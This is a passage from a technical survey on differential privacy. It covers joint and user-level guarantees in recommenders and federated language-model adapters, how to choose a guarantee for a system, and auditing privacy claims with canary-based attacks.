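In *Privacy-Utility-Bias Trade-offs for Privacy-Preserving Recommender Systems*, Parsarad and Wagner (2025) tested DP-SGD and local DP on four types of recommender, using data from MovieLens and the review site Yelp. Stronger privacy always reduced accuracy, but by different amounts, and neither mechanism was always better. The most sensitive recommender, a type of neural network called a variational autoencoder, became sharply worse for groups with little data. The experiments on joint DP described above report averages over users or ratings, which could hide a similar effect.

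For language models, many researchers now train LoRA adapters, which are small sets of weights added to a large model that usually stays fixed. A personal adapter on top of a shared model would suit joint DP well, since only the shared part would need noise. But *DP-FedLoRA* (2025) adds noise to every user's adapter and combines them all into one global model, so no part of the model is personal. *Beyond Parameter Aggregation* (2026) has clients share their models' answers to public prompts instead of the models' weights, and its guarantee covers single records.

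In *Personalized Federated Direct Preference Optimization via LoRA Adapters*, Jiang and Sarkar (2026) adapt language models to people's preferences and keep a personal adapter on each device. They describe this type of training as privacy-preserving because the preference data stays with the user. However, the server combines the users' base models by standard federated averaging, which adds no noise and therefore has no finite ε. Other users could still learn about someone's data from the shared model.

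In *SDFLoRA*, Shen, Lu and colleagues (2026) use the design closest to joint DP. Each client trains a shared adapter with noise and a private adapter without noise, on top of LLaMA-7B, a language model from 2023. They report that this works better than other ways of training adapters across clients and is robust to noise. But they clip the gradient of each record or small group of records, so the noise doesn't protect a client's whole dataset. The private adapter also causes the same problem as the personal layer in Huang and colleagues' experiment, because one record can change it and so affect the gradients of all the client's other records.

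Clipping each client's whole update would solve that problem, but their main experiment has only eight clients. If each update is clipped to norm C, replacing one client could move the average update by C/4. At ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁶, even a single round would then need noise of about 1.3C in every coordinate, while the average update has length at most C.

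## Which guarantee fits a given system, and how can the claim be checked?

Accuracy is no reason to pick a guarantee that leaves out somebody who can see the outputs. A designer should therefore settle who needs to be kept from learning what before comparing methods, in four steps:

1. List everything the system computes from users' data that someone might see. This includes logs, crash reports, published accuracy figures and any releases planned for later.
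2. Write down who can see each output.
3. Fix the unit of protection, such as one message, one visit or one person.
4. Choose the weakest guarantee that covers every observer, because a stronger one costs accuracy without protecting against anyone new. Then add up ε and δ over all the outputs that the same observer can see.

He's definition of joint DP is a good model for the second step because it specifies what the observer sees: everything the algorithm publishes while learning, the final policy, and the actions in all episodes except the protected one.

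The main official guidance on choosing and checking a guarantee is NIST's guidelines, finalised in March 2025, which are partly meant to help organisations judge vendors' claims, such as a promise that nobody in a database can ever be re-identified. In the December 2023 draft, Near and colleagues call user-level privacy the safest default and give a test for anything weaker. The designer describes a possible harm as two situations that an attacker wants to tell apart, such as a customer buying fewer than 30 pumpkin spice lattes or more than 200. If the datasets for the two situations aren't neighbours under the stated guarantee, the guarantee does not address that harm. Record-level privacy fails this test because its neighbours differ in only one purchase, while these datasets differ in more than 170. A guarantee that covers one month of purchases at a time also fails if the habit lasts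 all year.

The draft's table of DP variants omits joint DP, so anyone who uses the table for a personalised system has to work out separately which outputs the privacy claim doesn't cover.

### Three systems

If a company publishes one next-word model, everyone can see it, so it needs user-level full DP. Calling the training jointly private would not reduce the noise. If the company also publishes accuracy figures measured on users' messages, those figures need their own share of the privacy budget. Every later model trained on the same people's data also uses part of that budget.

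A film service that shows each user only their own suggestions can use user-level joint DP. It could learn the film factors with noise, then compute each user's suggestions from that user's own ratings. But the service may also show everyone a weekly list of the most-watched films, which depends on what each person watched. At ε = 0.1 per list, a year of lists adds 5.2 to the ε of the film factors.

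The service's log of suggestions can stay exact as long as only the trusted curator reads it. If an outside analytics firm gets the log, joint DP is no longer enough. The service could withhold the log or give the firm noisy counts. If the firm needs exact records, the service could randomise the suggestions themselves, as in the ad example.

The third system is a keyboard with a shared model and personal parts that stay on the phone. It needs different protection for different outputs:

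| Output | Who can see it | Protection |
|---|---|---|
| Every version of the shared model | Everyone | User-level DP, here with ε = 1 |
| Each phone's updates | The curator | None if users trust the curator, otherwise local DP or a cryptographic method |
| Personal parameters and the suggestions they produce | The phone's owner | None |
| The average of all personal parameters | The company's developers | User-level DP, here with ε = 0.1 and δ = 0 |
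| Crash reports | The company's developers | Leave out the personal parameters and anything computed from them |

The total ε is 1.1 against a developer who sees both the shared model and the average. Once the shared model is fixed, a change in user i's data can affect only user i's personal parameters. The average is therefore a second DP computation on the same data, and simple composition applies. The earlier lemma for reusing private outputs gives 1.2 because it also covers systems without a billboard.

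### When a "user" is one visit

Many papers on bandits and reinforcement learning prove joint DP for "users" who each appear once. The paper by He explicitly defines a "user" as the record of one episode. Readers can easily miss this and assume the guarantee covers a person who returns repeatedly.

*Shuffle Private Linear Contextual Bandits* (Chowdhury and Zhou, 2022) defines privacy at both the visit level and the user level. In the visit-level definition, neighbouring inputs differ in a single round, and the observer sees the actions from all the other rounds. In the user-level definition, neighbouring inputs can differ in every round where a particular person appears, and the observer sees only the actions from the remaining rounds.

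Suppose a health app claims visit-level joint DP with ε = 0.5 and δ = 10⁻⁶, and a patient uses it 20 times. By the group-privacy formula used earlier for email senders, the guarantee for all her visits together has ε = 10 and δ of about 0.034. A δ that large would allow an algorithm to publish the full history of one patient in 30.

The definitions also differ in how much they let the app use the patient's own history. Visit-level joint DP treats her other visits as if they belonged to other patients, so it limits how much Monday's symptoms can affect the plan she receives on Friday. User-level joint DP sets no such limit. An app that keeps a separate diary for each patient and bases her plans only on that diary satisfies the user-level definition with ε = 0, but can badly violate the visit-level one. User-level joint DP is therefore better in both respects for a service that is supposed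 to remember its users.

Chowdhury and Zhou get the user-level guarantee directly by modifying the private LinUCB algorithm, which adds noise to a tree of running sums. If nobody visits more than M₀ times, one person can change each sum by up to M₀ times as much as a single visit could, so the noise must have M₀ times the standard deviation, which is M₀² times the variance. For 20 visits these factors are 20 and 400, and the patient gets ε = 0.5 and δ = 10⁻⁶ for her whole history.

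This costs less accuracy than the size of the noise suggests. Ignoring logarithms and constants, the regret over T rounds is

d√T + d^{3/4} · √(M₀T/ε),

so the privacy term grows by a factor of √20, or about 4.5. With 25 features and ε = 0.5, it rises from about 16√T to 71√T, while the learning term stays at 25√T. Privacy goes from being the smaller part of the regret to being most of it.

Returning users can also narrow the gap in regret between shuffling, the paper's main subject, and a trusted curator. If everyone comes once, regret grows like T^{3/5} with shuffling, compared with √T for a trusted curator and T^{3/4} for local DP. If people may return up to T^{1/3} times (100 times in a million rounds), but at most once per shuffled batch, the shuffled and trusted-curator versions both have regret of order T^{2/3}. A company whose users return this often may gain little in the regret bound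 by asking them to trust it with raw data.

### When a "user" is an organisation

Joint DP excludes a phone owner's own output from its guarantee because the owner, who sees that output, already knows the data. This reasoning does not apply to a hospital, because the people who see its model are not the people whose records it was trained on.

Huang and colleagues' guarantee limits what one data owner's model reveals about people whose data belongs to another owner. It does not protect people whose data belongs to the same owner from each other. If a hospital gives its patients a diagnostic app built on its own model, joint DP does not limit what one patient can learn about another from the app, even if the guarantee is called "user-level".

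Making the whole hospital the unit does not fix this under joint DP, since the hospital's own model is still exempt. Under full DP it would protect every patient, but it would require a lot of noise. With 50 hospitals and updates clipped to length C, a single round at ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁶ needs noise of about 0.21C in each coordinate. For a model with a million parameters, the noise vector would be about 200 times as long as the largest possible average update.

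For this situation, where there are typically between 2 and 100 organisations, Liu and Smith (2023), in *On privacy and personalization in federated learning*, recommend using the record as the unit of privacy instead. Each organisation trains with DP-SGD on its own records and sets its own ε and δ per record. It adds the noise before sharing anything, so the guarantee also covers its own model. To recover some accuracy, the method pulls each model towards the average of all the models, in which the independent noise partly cancels. If every patient has only one record, this gives patient-level full DP. For a patient with a record at each of two hospitals, ε is the sum of the two hospitals' values.

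Liu and Smith used this approach in an entry that won first place in a US and UK government competition on pandemic forecasting. The task used a simulated outbreak among 7.7 million people, and each person's record included details of their contacts. One person's data could therefore appear in many records, and a per-person guarantee had to account for all of them. The entry used ε above 500, which allows probabilities to differ by a factor with more than 200 digits. Liu and Smith say they meant the noise as a practical defence, not a rigorous guarantee. Teams of attackers tested the entry, and those tests, rather than ε, provided some evidence about its safety.

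### Later releases and incomparable numbers

A jointly private service can lose its protection without any change to the training code. Suppose a film service keeps each user's personal vector private, then publishes the vectors for research. The original claim never protected a user against someone who sees that user's own vector. More generally, Near and colleagues note in the draft that using DP for one release does not reduce the risk from other releases based on the same data.

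Adding noise to individual vectors at that stage is rarely practical because, as with local DP, the noise has to hide a whole vector, not just its effect on an average. The service could reasonably publish a noisy average instead and keep the vectors where they are.

Even two claims with the same unit and the same observers can be hard to compare, because the same guarantee can be stated with different values of ε and δ. In the draft's example, one guarantee corresponds to both ε = 1.45 with δ = 10⁻² and ε = 4.39 with δ = 10⁻²⁰. Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of about 2.24 times the sensitivity gives both pairs, so a company using it could report an ε about a third as large by choosing the larger δ. Near and colleagues advise publishing the original noise parameters so that others can calculate ε at a δ of their choice.

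### Testing a claim by attacking it

A careful description can establish whom a guarantee is supposed to protect, but the code may still contain mistakes. Auditors look for them by planting test users, called canaries, and trying to detect those users.

*Privacy in Theory, Bugs in Practice* (2026) gives the general procedure. Before each run, the auditor flips a coin to decide whether to include the canary. An attack then gives the output a score for how likely it is that the canary was there, and answers yes if the score is above a threshold. After many runs, the auditor counts the correct and incorrect answers, calculates confidence intervals for the error rates, and converts them into a lower bound on ε. The conversion rearranges the earlier limit on membership inference:

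ε ≥ ln( (true-positive rate − δ) / false-positive rate ).

The attack's "no" answers give a second bound of the same form, and the auditor uses the larger one.

Suppose the attack answers yes in 300 of 1,000 runs with the canary and in 50 of 1,000 runs without it. The observed rates suggest an ε of at least ln 6, or 1.8, but chance may have helped. With 95 per cent confidence, the true-positive rate is at least 27.2 per cent and the false-positive rate at most 6.5 per cent, so ε is at least about 1.4. A company that claimed ε = 1 almost certainly has a bug or a faulty proof. (The auditor has to fix the threshold on separate runs, since picking the most favourable one afterwards would exaggerate the result.)

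The number of runs limits what an audit can find. Even if the attack were right in all 2,000 runs, the same calculation would prove only that ε is at least 5.6. A company that claimed ε = 8 would therefore pass this audit even if it had added no noise.

*Canaries in the Bank* (Aketi, Ullah and Gade, 2026) audits Private Evolution, a method for producing synthetic text, at the user level. In this method, a server sends out a bank of candidate texts, and each phone votes for the ones closest to its user's own texts. The server receives only noisy vote totals and uses the most popular candidates to generate new ones. The auditors replaced 64 of the 8,192 candidates with probes designed to attract the canary's votes, then ran a million trials with the canary among the eligible users and a million without. An eligible canary took part in a given round only 10 per cent of the time, as a real user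 would.

The theoretical ε was 1.695. The table shows the highest lower bound that each type of attack achieved with five different canaries.

| Attack | Yelp reviews | Tweets |
|---|---|---|
| Real user as canary, no probes | 0.268 | 0.252 |
| Real user as canary, best paraphrased probes | 0.560 | 0.682 |
| Artificial user with random strings, best probes | 1.110 | 1.088 |

Random strings probably work best because hardly any ordinary user votes for them, so the canary's votes stand out. The results are consistent with the claim and suggest that people who write normal text are less exposed than in the worst case. However, the real users' ε could be higher than the lower bound of 0.682, because a better attack might find more leakage. Aketi and colleagues note that running so many trials in a production system would take a lot of resources.

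Training a large model even a hundred times would be infeasible. Auditors can instead use a single run, include each of many canaries with probability one half, and count how many they correctly classify as included or excluded. *Optimizing Canaries for Privacy Auditing with Metagradient Descent* (2025) describes this as much more efficient, though the bounds can be looser. *Let's Ask Gauss* (2026) tries to tighten them by combining the auditor's observations of the canaries throughout training.

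A one-run audit can miss even a gross error. *Early Discoveries of Algorithmist I* (2026) reports a test with 200 canary users, in which the auditor made 100 guesses about an algorithm that claimed ε = 4. When the researchers removed the noise completely as a check, the auditor got all 100 guesses right, but the test still did not reject the claim. At ε = 4, an attacker may be right up to 98.2 per cent of the time, so 100 correct guesses in a row could occur with a probability of about 0.16 even if the claim were true. Reaching the usual 5 per cent threshold would have taken about 166. Before relying on an audit that found no violation, a reader should ask whether it would have caught a version without noise.

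Federated training allows a more precise method, described in *One-shot Empirical Privacy Estimation for Federated Learning* (2023). Canary clients send random updates of the maximum permitted length, and after training the auditor measures how closely the final model aligns with each one. With millions of dimensions, a random direction is almost perpendicular to any unrelated direction, so any alignment comes from the canary. In simulations of the Gaussian mechanism with ten million dimensions and a true ε of 1, the estimates averaged 1.00 and typically varied by 0.07. With ten thousand dimensions, they varied by 0.41. These are estimates for one kind of canary, not proven lower bounds.

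Software can make the figures harder to interpret. The *PrivacyGuard* (2025) toolkit offers two ways to turn attack results into an "empirical epsilon". One reports the highest upper confidence limit across all thresholds. This is a cautious way to monitor leakage, but a value above the claimed ε would not by itself refute the claim.

### Auditing a joint claim

All of these audits test an output, such as a common model or a noisy total, that the same observer would see under full or joint DP. The attacker in *CANIFE* (2022) is a rogue client, much like the other users in joint DP, but it still looks for the canary in the combined update. To audit a personalised system, one needs every output except the canary's own.

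For the film service, an auditor could set up a test account with a distinctive history that includes several obscure films, along with 50 fake accounts whose histories match it except for those films. In half the runs, the auditor replaces the test account's entire history with an ordinary one. The account stays in place, so the list of people who receive suggestions doesn't change. The auditor then uses an attack to guess which history the test account had, based on the film factors, the weekly lists and the suggestions to all the other accounts. The conversion to ε is the same as before.

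If the auditor included the test account's own suggestions, a sound system would fail the audit, because those suggestions are allowed to reveal the history. Checking the other accounts one at a time could let an unsound system pass. In the earlier example where two users can recover a secret bit by comparing their coin flips, each user's output alone gives a lower bound of zero, however many runs the auditor makes.

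With a billboard algorithm, auditing the published message is enough in theory, because the canary can affect other users' results only through that message. But a real service may have a shared cache, or may paste one customer's history into another customer's prompt. Only a test of the finished suggestions would catch leaks like these.

The audit also has to use the same privacy unit as the claim. To test a user-level claim, the auditor changes all of the canary's visits and ignores every suggestion the canary received. To test a visit-level claim, the auditor changes a single visit and uses the suggestions from the canary's other visits as evidence.
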